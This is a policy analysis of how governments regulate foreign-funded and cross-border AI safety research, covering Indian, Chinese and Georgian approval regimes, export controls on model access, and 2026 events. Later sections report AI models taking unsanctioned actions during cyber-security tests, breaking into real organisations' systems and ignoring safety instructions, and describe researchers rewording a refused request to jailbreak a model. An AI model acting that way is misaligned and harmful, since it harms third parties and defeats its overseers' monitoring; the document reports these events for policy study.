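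Most of the recipients' complaints about delay date from the changeover. Organisations originally had until 31 March 2021 to open the new account, and the government later extended the deadline to 30 June. India suffered its worst wave of Covid-19 between those dates. Aid groups said that they could not accept foreign donations because their accounts were not ready, and that the regranting ban prevented them from sharing money with local partners. These were serious problems, but they do not show how long an ordinary payment takes now, and there seem to be no published figures on that or on how often the branch holds up a transfer to ask questions.

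For an established organisation, the bank account is probably the least burdensome of the Act's main requirements. The recipient opens it once, whereas prior permission, renewal of registration and payment in instalments can interrupt the work repeatedly. Cross-country studies of foreign aid cannot confirm this, because they assess restrictive laws as a whole and do not isolate the effect of a bank account requirement.

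A single bank account like India's would be most useful for tracking AI safety donors who publish nothing, as long as they gave openly and in their own names. It would probably miss the fees that foreign developers pay for tests, however large.

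## Government approval of individual foreign-funded projects

India's designated account lets officials see who funds a laboratory, but not what its researchers plan to do. To learn that in advance, officials have to read the research proposals, as they do in India for health research with foreign partners and in China for international research on Chinese genetic material. These two systems are more relevant to AI safety than the rules for charities are, because the officials who run them are concerned with the content of the research and what leaves the country. Georgia has a much broader rule that requires government consent for most foreign grants, whether they fund science or campaigning.

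### India's screening of health research

In the early 1980s the Indian government created the Health Ministry's Screening Committee (HMSC) to examine health research that involves foreign money or foreign collaborators. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the government's main medical research body, helps run it. A private laboratory needs the committee's approval for the project and separate clearance under the FCRA for the money.

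Only Indian researchers can apply to the screening committee. In June 2022, India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2022) told government institutions to seek approval from the ministry that oversees them instead, which left the committee with mainly nongovernmental applicants. ICMR scientists, however, must still apply to the committee. Projects funded by the World Health Organization are exempt, according to *Health Ministry Screening Committee (HMSC)*, a guide from AIIMS, a public medical college in Delhi.

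The head of the government's Department of Health Research chairs the committee. Its other members come from more than a dozen government bodies, including the home, foreign and defence ministries, and four independent experts advise on the science. The committee asks for the methods, the budget, the role of each laboratory and the project's relevance to India's health priorities, according to ICMR's official guidance, *Health Ministry's Screening Committee (HMSC)*. The members also consider whether the work could help someone build a biological weapon, who will own any inventions, and whether the project needs a foreign partner.

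Under the stricter limits, researchers may send a foreign laboratory samples from fewer than 10% of participants, and only for quality control. They may share anonymised or analysed data, but never raw data. A similar rule would badly hurt joint work on AI safety, because foreign partners usually need raw transcripts to check claims about a model's behaviour.

ICMR publishes the projects that the committee approves. *An Overview of International Collaborative Research Projects in Health Research* (ICMR, 2020) is the fifth volume in a series that goes back to January 2000. ICMR does not appear to publish the number of refusals or withdrawn applications, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate. The conditions attached to approvals give some idea of what the committee objects to. In July 2025 the committee approved a study of maternal and newborn health at two centres but excluded a third,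 which had no valid FCRA clearance (ICMR, 2025). In January 2026 it told a project with Gates Foundation money to sign a data-sharing agreement and required foreign investigators to get permission from two ministries before any visit (ICMR, 2026). Much of this has little to do with the science, and the committee seems to spend part of its time enforcing other laws.

### How long the Indian screening takes, and why

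The committee now meets monthly, but ICMR's guidance sets no deadline for a decision. No official figure for processing time seems to exist. Any such figure would understate how long researchers wait, because ICMR counts an application as submitted only when the last document has arrived.

The best evidence comes from researchers who mention the delay in their papers. *Community-based asthma assessment in young children* describes a study in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan that needed an additional eight months for the committee's approval. The team enrolled its first child in Bangladesh in September 2019 and its first in India in August 2020, although the pandemic may explain part of that gap.

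The order of approvals caused much of the delay to a trial in newborn babies. According to *Issues, challenges, and the way forward in conducting clinical trials among neonates*, the Health Ministry's Screening Committee (HMSC) accepted an application only after the ethics committee at every hospital, and then the national drug regulator, had approved the trial. The HMSC also met only once every three months. ICMR's *Consideration of international collaborative projects by Health Ministry's Screening Committee (HMSC)* (2014) confirms that schedule and shows that ICMR's technical divisions were allowed another three months for their own review.

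The rules cause this kind of delay, so hiring more staff would not remove it. If the drug regulator needs four months and the screening committee needs three, researchers wait seven months when the reviews happen in sequence and four when they happen together. Quarterly meetings add about six weeks to the average wait even if the committee has no backlog, while monthly meetings add about two. *The neonatal gut microbiome and global health* describes an American-funded trial in the state of Odisha whose researchers had exceptional help from senior officials but still lost most of the time to the infrequent meetings of national and state committees.

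There is much less evidence of understaffing. *Multicenter collaborative for orthopaedic research in India* called the drug regulator "severely understaffed", but that was in 2008 and concerned a different body. The committee's staffing and backlog are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the asthma study's eight months came from the rules, a shortage of reviewers or the applicants' paperwork. ICMR could make this much clearer by publishing application dates alongside the approval dates it already publishes.

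These are only three studies, and researchers have little reason to mention a quick approval in a paper. Most of the delays probably also predate the monthly meetings. But even half of an eight-month wait would probably be too long for a three-person AI safety laboratory.

### China's permits for genetic research

China treats "human genetic resources" as a national asset. The term covers samples such as blood and tissue, and the genetic data derived from them. Researchers need a government permit to collect or store certain samples, to send them abroad, or to study them with a foreign partner. Foreign organisations and the institutions they control may not collect the material themselves, as Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation Rules for the Human Genetic Resources Regulation* notes, so they need a Chinese partner. According to Hogan Lovells' *China update human genetic resources administration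 rules support HGR implementing rules*, the National Health Commission took over issuing the permits from the science ministry on 1 May 2024.

Sending genetic data abroad normally requires only filing with the government and giving it a copy of the data. If the transfer could affect public health, national security or the public interest, the authorities must first carry out a security review, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Implementation Rules for Human Genetic Resources Regulations*.

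The science ministry eased several requirements in rules that took effect on 1 July 2023. *Detailed Rules on Human Genetic Resources Released* (Li, 2023) gives the official aim as more efficient management. Drug companies and researchers had complained that approvals were slow and cumbersome, and Caixin Global (2024) linked the wider reforms to these complaints. The government also wanted more international drug trials in China.

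The biggest change was a narrower definition of genetic information. Clinical, image, protein and metabolic data no longer count, according to DLA Piper's *Implementation Rules of Human Genetic Resource Regulations*, so a hospital can share heart scans with a foreign university without a genetic permit. The ministry also merged some overlapping permits. Clinical trials that send no material abroad can now usually register instead of seeking approval, and small changes to an approved project need only a written statement, according to Ropes & Gray's *China Unveils Implementing Rules on the Administration of Human Genetic Resources* (2023). Exports and exploratory research with foreign partners still need a permit. The rules remain unclear in places, and Morgan Lewis' *How China's Detailed Human Genetic Resources Rules May Impact Multinational Life Science* (2023) notes that they do not settle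 the status of "biomarker" data.

In *Statistic tells*, Song, Liu and Meng (2025) counted the permits in official records. The international figures for 2021 and 2022 below come from the percentages they report.

| Year | All permits | Permits for international cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,690 | about 3,660 |
| 2022 | 6,900 | about 4,730 |
| 2023 | 5,382 | 3,853 |
| 2024 | 2,214 | 1,871 |

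The total fell by 59% in the first full year of the new rules, and collection permits fell by 82%, from 1,427 to 251. Song and colleagues mainly credit the narrower definition and the merged permits. This is plausible, because the merger made collection permits redundant. But they also suggest in their conclusion that stricter checks led applicants to withdraw weak applications, which would mean the system had become harsher. The records cannot confirm or rule this out, because they contain no refusals, withdrawn applications or processing times. They also do not show whether international research declined. International permits halved, but some of the missing projects may have gone ahead after registering.

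The penalties are slightly more informative. The ministry issued eight between 2015 and 2020 and none from 2021 to 2024. In an earlier case, it revoked two of AstraZeneca's permits because the company had transferred leftover samples without authorisation. A Shanghai court also convicted a defendant who had forged the seals of a hospital and an ethics committee to speed up a permit. The forgery suggests that slow approvals can tempt people to cheat on research that officials might have allowed, though one case proves little about the whole system.

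China's main foreign applicants are multinational drug companies, which can afford specialist lawyers and a Chinese subsidiary. Small AI safety groups would find the same procedure much harder. The distinction between registering and seeking approval would be easier to apply to AI safety research. A government could ask researchers to register tests of publicly available models and require approval only for a few projects with dangerous results. This rule would be harder to enforce, though, because a researcher can email a method for defeating a model's safeguards, leaving customs no shipment to inspect.

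### Two disputes over missing approval

Two Indian cases show how hard it is to detect projects that skip the screening. In both, the scientists disputed the accusations.

In 2014 the Manipal Centre for Virus Research, which belonged to a private university in Karnataka, began studying the causes of sudden fevers with money from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. By 2016 the project covered 32 hospitals in ten states. *Centre for Disease Control and Prevention* (2020), an answer to a question in parliament by India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, says that in April 2019 the ministry told the Manipal centre not to do foreign-funded research without prior approval from ICMR or the screening committee. The fever surveillance had ended seven months earlier. According to The Wire, officials later said that the centre had lacked permission for the study.

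They also accused the centre of keeping samples of Nipah, a deadly virus, in a laboratory without the necessary safeguards. Its director, G. Arunkumar, denied this. The home ministry suspended the university's FCRA clearance in January 2020. Arunkumar said in The News Minute's *Ministry of Home Affairs suspends Manipal Academy of Higher Education's FCRA license* that he had written to contest the allegations and was waiting for a reply. The virologists said the health ministry had approved their handling of the samples, which were inactivated and could not infect anyone.

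The government has not explained how it learned that the approval was missing. The university had publicised its CDC grant, and BioSpectrum India quoted H. Vinod Bhat calling it "a landmark achievement". So either the officials responsible for screening missed a public project in 32 hospitals, or they knew about it and did not object for years.

The second dispute concerned a study of bats and bat hunters in Nagaland, in India's far northeast. In 2017 scientists from the National Centre for Biological Sciences (NCBS) in Bengaluru took blood samples from both and tested them for antibodies to filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola. Their partner was Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, and the US Defense Department provided part of the money. The resulting paper, published in October 2019, listed two researchers from the Wuhan Institute of Virology among its authors. In February 2020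 ICMR announced an inquiry into the study, which had nothing to do with the new coronavirus.

The Hindu obtained a February 2021 health ministry report, which said that the study lacked ICMR's approval, that the Bengaluru laboratory was not equipped for such tests, and that investigators had found "concerning lapses". The report also said that the publication had "raised serious concerns", so officials apparently learned of the study from its publication, more than two years after the fieldwork. The director of NCBS, Satyajit Mayor, said he was not aware of any lapses.

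Mayor told ThePrint (*Nagaland bats, Wuhan's 'Bat Lady', US defence funds, lost ICMR probe*) that the Department of Atomic Energy, which oversees NCBS, had approved the grant. NCBS also said that Duke-NUS, not NCBS, had received the American money directly, and that the Wuhan researchers had only supplied materials to Duke-NUS. Where the money went may matter legally, because The Wire's *Controversy and Confusion Over The Hindu's Report of Bengaluru Scientists' Study* quotes guidance that approval is necessary when there is foreign collaboration "and money will be transferred into India". If no money entered India, NCBS could argue that it did not need the committee's approval.

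Experts disagreed about this too. N.K. Ganguly, a former head of ICMR, said that any such project needed the committee's clearance, while the virologist Gagandeep Kang said that ICMR had no business raising concerns about a study by an institution under another department. The health ministry later issued an order, in June 2022, that was close to Kang's position for new projects. A similar study by NCBS would now go to the Department of Atomic Energy, which NCBS says approved the first one.

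The inquiry had limited practical effect. The ministry did not publish its findings, and the two departments kept arguing about where to store the samples. According to ThePrint's *Safety is key, health ministry says*, the lead researcher said in 2021 that the study was continuing, but the health ministry did not know this.

Neither case provides public evidence that the screening system itself found a project that had avoided it. The Nagaland study became known because the scientists published it, which people with something to hide would not have done. Officials who relied on publications to monitor AI safety research would mostly catch open researchers who had misunderstood the rules. They would probably catch them sooner than in virology, since AI researchers often post results within weeks, but they would miss tests whose results stay private.

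### Georgia's consent for foreign grants

Georgia has required government consent for most foreign grants since April 2025. The *Law of Georgia on Grants* (1996), as amended, requires a foreign donor to submit the draft agreement to the government or a body it authorises. The law covers both money and gifts in kind, including those for scientific research.

Several scientific programmes are exempt, including the European Union's Horizon Europe, the student exchange scheme Erasmus+ and grants from Germany's academic exchange service. Support for individuals to study or do scientific work abroad is also exempt. A laboratory in Tbilisi could therefore study AI safeguards on a Horizon Europe grant without government consent, but would need consent to do the same work with an American foundation's money.

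In March 2026 Georgia's parliament greatly expanded the law to cover foreign payments for work that aims to influence the government or "any part of the society" on domestic or foreign policy, even if the recipient provides expertise or services in return. A foreign foundation that paid a local expert a fair price to write a brief on AI regulation would therefore need government consent, whereas in India a genuine fee for services can fall outside the FCRA. People who break the Georgian law face up to six years in prison, according to ICNL's *Amendments to Georgia's Law on Grants and Related Legislation* (2026). Existing grantees had one month to seek consent for unspent money. The government then had a month to answer, and any grantee it refused had to stop spending, according to the Parliament of Georgia.

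Georgia's parliament had to correct its grants law within six weeks. Nika Simonishvili, a Georgian lawyer, said in JAMnews' *Lawyers on amendments to Georgia's grants law* that the March wording had covered virtually all foreign transfers into the country, even payments for commercial services provided to embassies. In April parliament narrowed the law for embassies and accredited international organisations, and exempted the Georgian Red Cross and lenders such as the World Bank. Embassies still need government consent to pay someone to shape Georgian policy.

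Foreign Minister Maka Botchorishvili said in April that the government had reviewed 165 applications over the past year and approved 95% of them, according to OC Media's *Georgian Parliament adopts exceptions to controversial grants law*. That implies about eight refusals. The approval rate could be high even if the approval requirement deterred many grants, because the figure excludes donors who cancelled a grant or never applied. OC Media notes reports of such cancellations.

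Botchorishvili added that the government had refused only projects directed against Georgia's national interests. Applicants cannot easily predict a decision from that standard. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had objected in October 2025 that the law contained "no clear and objective criteria for refusal", as BM.ge's *Venice Commission Publishes Review of Georgia's Foreign Agents and Grants Legislation* reported.

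The original draft gave the government ten days to decide, according to InterPressNews' *Changes to the 'Grants Law'* (2025). The two articles on consent now in force set no deadline and leave much of the procedure to the government. Groups that fail to get consent will also have fewer alternatives. The Messenger's *Georgia to Close State Grant Management Agency by Year-End, Kobakhidze Says* (2026) reports that the state agency the government set up in 2025 to replace some of the foreign funding will close by the end of 2026.

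Georgia's government is openly hostile to foreign-funded civil society, so its record is a poor guide to how a friendlier government would treat a technical laboratory. The record is more relevant to AI policy institutes, because they try to change policy and that work would clearly fall under the March amendments.

### What makes approval workable

The scope of an approval rule probably matters most. Researchers need to know before they start whether the rule applies to them. They can tell if it depends on a fact, such as whether blood samples will leave the country, but not reliably if it depends on whether their work might influence part of society. The Nagaland dispute shows that even specialists can disagree when two departments claim the same project. A rule for AI safety should therefore avoid vague terms like "sensitive AI research" and name specific activities, such as sending a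 foreign partner a working method for defeating an unreleased model's safeguards.

The reviewers also have to understand the work. India's committee includes independent scientists as well as security officials, whereas Georgia's law does not require any expert to read a scientific proposal. Independent experts would be harder to find in AI safety, because many of the people who could judge a proposal work for AI developers or depend on the same few funders as the applicant. A government testing institute could supply some reviewers, but they might be assessing the institute's competitors or partners.

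A deadline for approving projects should include the time officials spend asking for more documents, and missing it should have a consequence. India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act only requires officials to explain the delay, which does not help an applicant who has run out of money. For low-risk work, a government could treat a missed deadline as approval. It would reasonably refuse to do that for experiments with dangerous viruses or tools for cyber-attacks, so it needs enough reviewers and frequent meetings to decide those cases on time.

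Reasons for a refusal are useful when the applicant can act on them. The Indian centre that the committee excluded in July 2025 learned that it lacked FCRA clearance, which it could then try to obtain. A Georgian group told only that its project threatens the national interest has nothing to correct. Publishing the reasons would also help other researchers avoid the same mistake, and officials could withhold sensitive details.

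If applicants cannot appeal, the officials who refuse a project are the final judges of their own reasons. ICMR's guidance for applicants does not mention an appeal. The Georgian draft of 2025 let applicants challenge a decision but kept it in force during the challenge, so a donor could win in court after the grant had expired. For a one-year AI safety project, an appeal would have to be decided within weeks to be of much use, and the person who hears it should not belong to the body that refused the application.

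## What crosses the border when a model is tested abroad

Indian or Chinese officials regulating joint health research can look for blood samples leaving the country, but a model evaluation may involve no shipment. If a British institute tests an American company's unreleased model, the model can stay on a server in Virginia while prompts, answers, technical documents and perhaps staff cross the Atlantic. Different people can see each of these, and different laws apply to them.

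### Access to the model

Many tests need only query access. The tester sends prompts over the internet, usually through an API (a connection that lets one program use another), and receives the model's answers. The developer can record every prompt and answer, and a cloud company that hosts the model may hold some of the records. Governments do not normally see these records.

American export law has mostly not restricted query access. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions are still on the bureau's website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But in June 2026 the department treated access to two Anthropic models as a controlled release, under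 an order it lifted on 30 June (HSF Kramer, 2026). A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks that power now. A foreign tester therefore generally needs no licence to query an American model, but the department could quickly change that with a letter to one developer.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge, so sending weights abroad gives away far more than answering prompts. In January 2025 BIS began to require a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). The rule sorted countries into three tiers, exempting the first and setting a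 presumption of denial for the third, which included China (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). Because weights are easy to copy, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also required cloud companies to ask certain customers whether they planned to export a model.

The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that this announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Holland & Knight (2026) expects little practical change, since the GAO cannot make BIS enforce the licence requirement for weights. The requirement therefore remains law, but BIS does not enforce it. Few testers need weights, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to send them.

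Some testers use the same connection to query a model with its safeguards removed, and the answers can be much more dangerous. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off developers' filters as a trusted partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and its American counterpart often receives models in a similar state. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests without the usual filters and monitoring in which the models kept their safety training, and says the company sometimes uses "helpful-only" versions that lack this training too. The developer always knows about such access because it has to grant it. No American or British statute appears to single out this access, so contracts mostly set the terms.

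Developers often give testers confidential documents. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Export law applies more clearly to these documents than to prompts, because it has always covered "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. But most technology can be sent to a country like Britain without a licence, and in practice a confidentiality agreement probably limits the tester more than export law does.

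### Deemed exports

Under American law, an export can happen without anything leaving the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled technical document to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. The company needs whatever licence it would need to send the document there. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents or to published information.

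If the government controls access to a model as well as documents about it, deemed exports become much harder to avoid. The National Law Review (2026) warns that foreign employees could receive a deemed export through an internal tool that automatically sends their requests to the model. An American nonprofit that tests models would have to check the citizenship of everyone who could use its software, including people who never meant to query the controlled model.

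Citizenship is also a rough guide to risk. Mint reports that in October 2026 American prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. He is a Saudi citizen and a permanent resident of the United States, so the deemed-export rule would have treated him like an American. The charge is unproven, and Mint doesn't report that he acted for a foreign government.

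### Money, traffic and results

A foreign tester may need no foreign money, but commercial evaluators charge fees. Banks and tax authorities can see these fees, though laws on foreign donations often exclude them, as India's does. Evaluators may also take foreign investment. Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that tests models for American developers, has raised about $80 million from investors including the American firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* An Israeli official would see a company with foreign funding, while an American official would see a foreign contractor with American backers.

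In a cyber-security test, the model also sends commands to other computers. The evaluator can best observe this traffic, because the developer may see what the model writes but not where the commands go. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that customers cannot see much of an evaluator's infrastructure. If the traffic reaches a stranger's computer, laws against unauthorised access may apply, whichever country the tester is in.

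The test results may be the most sensitive material, especially prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The tester holds them, and usually the developer does too. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that AISI would keep its methods confidential and publish only selected results. According to NIST, officials from across the US government may take part in the American centre's evaluations. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says the centre's staff now also report informally to a White House office. A foreign developer that gave the centre access might reasonably ask who would read the results.

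If a model's test results count as controlled technology, emailing them to one colleague abroad could require an export licence, but export law generally doesn't apply if they are posted on a public website. That exemption makes sense for ordinary science, but a working method for defeating safeguards is more dangerous when published than when sent to one colleague.

### European law on outside evaluators

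The European Union's AI Act does more to create a role for outside evaluators than to restrict them. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The European Commission can also evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or to the source code. A voluntary code of practice calls for signatories to use independent outside evaluators in many cases.

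Neither the Act nor the code appears to require a developer's evaluators to be European, or a foreign tester to notify the Commission before querying a model. The Commission could therefore be unaware that a Canadian nonprofit had tested a French model, even though it could demand access to an American model sold in Europe.

### Four hard cases

If a register used the obvious definition of a cross-border evaluation, a test in which the tester and the developer are in different countries, some tests would be hard to find and others would be missed completely.

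If the American centre downloads the published weights of a Chinese model and tests it on its own computers, this meets the definition, but only a public file has crossed the border, perhaps months earlier. The Chinese developer sees at most one download among thousands and learns nothing about the tests. An American register would include them only if the centre reported them, and the keepers of a Chinese register could not detect them. Private testers can do the same. Mint, citing Reuters, reports that Irregular found that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai carried out complex attacks in simulations and repeatedly ignored safety instructions. Z.ai publishes the weights of many of its models, so Irregular may not have needed its cooperation.

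Testing is much easier to detect when a British institute queries an unreleased American model on American servers. The developer has to open an account, agree on the scope and perhaps switch off filters, so the developer and the institute both hold records that officials could compare. When the tester is AISI, though, the British government already knows about the test. It would learn more from a register if the tester were a private British laboratory with the same access.

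An Indian citizen who tests models in California as an employee of an American developer does not meet the definition, because the tester works for the developer and both are in the same country. There might still be a deemed export under American law if the employee saw something controlled. Only the employer knows who saw what, so a register that covered these cases would have to collect staff lists, and most of its entries would describe ordinary employment.

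A student in Nairobi might spend $20 to send 500 prompts to an American model through a public API, to find out whether it gives harmful medical advice in Swahili. This is a cross-border model evaluation, but the developer's records would show only a paying customer, and only the student would know it was a test. A register would miss nearly all work of this kind unless students knew about it and chose to file.

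How easily a registrar could find a test depends mainly on whether someone has to grant special access. Developers keep a record when they open an unreleased model, remove safeguards or share confidential documents, so a registrar could find those tests by asking a handful of companies. Tests of published weights or public products need no such access, so the registrar could not find them this way.

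### How institutes and companies test across borders

Government testing across borders depends almost entirely on voluntary agreements like AISI's. According to The Indian Express, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the announcement did not name every model.

These agreements do not guarantee access. A month earlier, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume any arrangement is permanent.

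The British and American institutes had also signed a memorandum of understanding and begun joint testing by 2024, according to an early account by the AI Security Institute. They later examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and both companies published what they learned. NIST explains that the American centre's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments. A foreign partner could not easily join these arrangements.

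A wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights. Each institute could run its own copy, so none had to negotiate access to a company's servers. This approach is useful for research on testing methods, but governments cannot use it to learn about the unreleased models that worry them most.

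Private evaluators work faster and publish less. Irregular, a private evaluator founded in 2023, has about 45 employees. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that testing a model before release typically takes at least thousands of simulations, with a usual turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. An evaluation could therefore finish long before the 28-day deadline for an ordinary filing on Britain's foreign influence register. The customer decides how much of the result to publish, so outsiders may never learn that a particular test took place.

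### What went unseen in 2026

In the summer of 2026 it emerged that models from four American developers had broken into real organisations' systems during tests at Irregular. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. AISI had a separate incident in its tests.

Anthropic discovered the Irregular cases because of an unrelated disclosure by OpenAI, which announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents at Irregular, the earliest from April. On 27 July it told Irregular and notified two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

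Other developers heard from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular informed it on 29 July, and Meta also learned of its case from the company, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Google was the last to confirm publicly, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

| Models and tester | Date of events | Private notice | Public disclosure |
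|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, at Irregular | From April | Anthropic told Irregular, 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's, at Irregular | May | Irregular told OpenAI, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta's, at Irregular | May | Irregular told Meta, late July | Early August |
| Google's, at Irregular | May | Irregular told Google, late July | 18 September |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, at AISI | 25–28 July | AISI told OpenAI, 3 August | Early August |

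The May dates come from Constantin, who places all the Irregular incidents in that month, but Anthropic's account puts at least one of its incidents in April.

In Anthropic's case, at least 12 weeks passed between the first incident and its discovery, but only six days between discovery and publication. The incidents were hard to find. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools also flag the simulated attacks a model is supposed to carry out. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A form filed before the tests would not have helped, because the people filing it mistakenly believed that the models had no internet access.

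The AI Security Institute (AISI) found its incident much sooner. Its security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. They relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and it found no resulting harm outside the test. OpenAI heard about its model's part in the incident six days after AISI discovered it.

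Once the parties knew, disclosure was largely each company's choice. OpenAI published six days after Irregular contacted it, while Google's confirmation came about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers. Google may have needed time to investigate, but Irregular says all the cases came from the same underlying issue. On 7 August, Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

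Irregular later published its own account, saying it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* noted that the account did not give the total number of incidents. Only three developers had come forward by then. A contractor has good reasons to let its customers speak first, including its duty of confidentiality, but an official relying on public statements at the end of August would have missed Google.

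Governments had little visible part in any of this, apart from AISI's handling of its own tests. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions notifying a government in its account of the Irregular incidents, though either may have done so privately. The companies did not answer Martin's question about whether law enforcement had contacted them. Their accounts also omit where the affected organisations were. Some could have been in countries unconnected to the developer or the tester, and those countries' governments would have had no reason to know about the tests.

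Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reported that AISI and Anthropic published a fuller review of the AISI incident on 23 October. Earlier that month, Narayan said the British government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents, including ways to contain them and support the people affected.

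## How the United States limited foreign testers in 2026

Foreign institutes can test unreleased American models only with the developers' permission, and in 2026 the US government intervened twice. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, which journalists soon obtained, ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to two models. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, but no text of that request is public.

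### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable to the public with extra safeguards and Mythos only to trusted partners (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Three days later, on Friday evening, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

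According to the text in News Times (2026), Anthropic needed an individual licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order applied worldwide and covered deemed exports, so it also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

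Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review.

The letter cited two legal grounds (Mayer Brown, 2026). One is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

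The regulation is a poor match for the order, because it concerns a defined set of countries and the order also covered Britons and Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic objection that a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. The department also said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

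The department could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a very large number of Fable's answers, a practice known as distillation. But the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a lawsuit on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no court appears to have settled whether access is an export.

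### The government's concern and Anthropic's objections

The letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. It did not say what had prompted the warning. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards.

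At Anthropic's request, security expert Katie Moussouris read the research paper behind the concern. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she said the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, so the researchers reworded the request. Moussouris also signed a letter from security specialists that called the directive misguided.

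Anthropic similarly said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic's staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a method that defeated them all. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

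This is a strong objection to the directive, though Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest and the government has not published its evidence. The simplicity of the flaws is weaker evidence than the company suggested, because researchers often test methods on known flaws so they can check the answers, and a method that works on easy flaws might also work on serious ones. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more persuasive, since the ban would barely hinder a spy who could get the same help elsewhere.

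Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts. The US government may already have reviewed one release informally. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a story that teiss carried, that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

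According to The Free Press Journal, the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. A user's internet address shows roughly where they are, but the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French citizen in Boston. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted that people would have to prove their citizenship to use the company's models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

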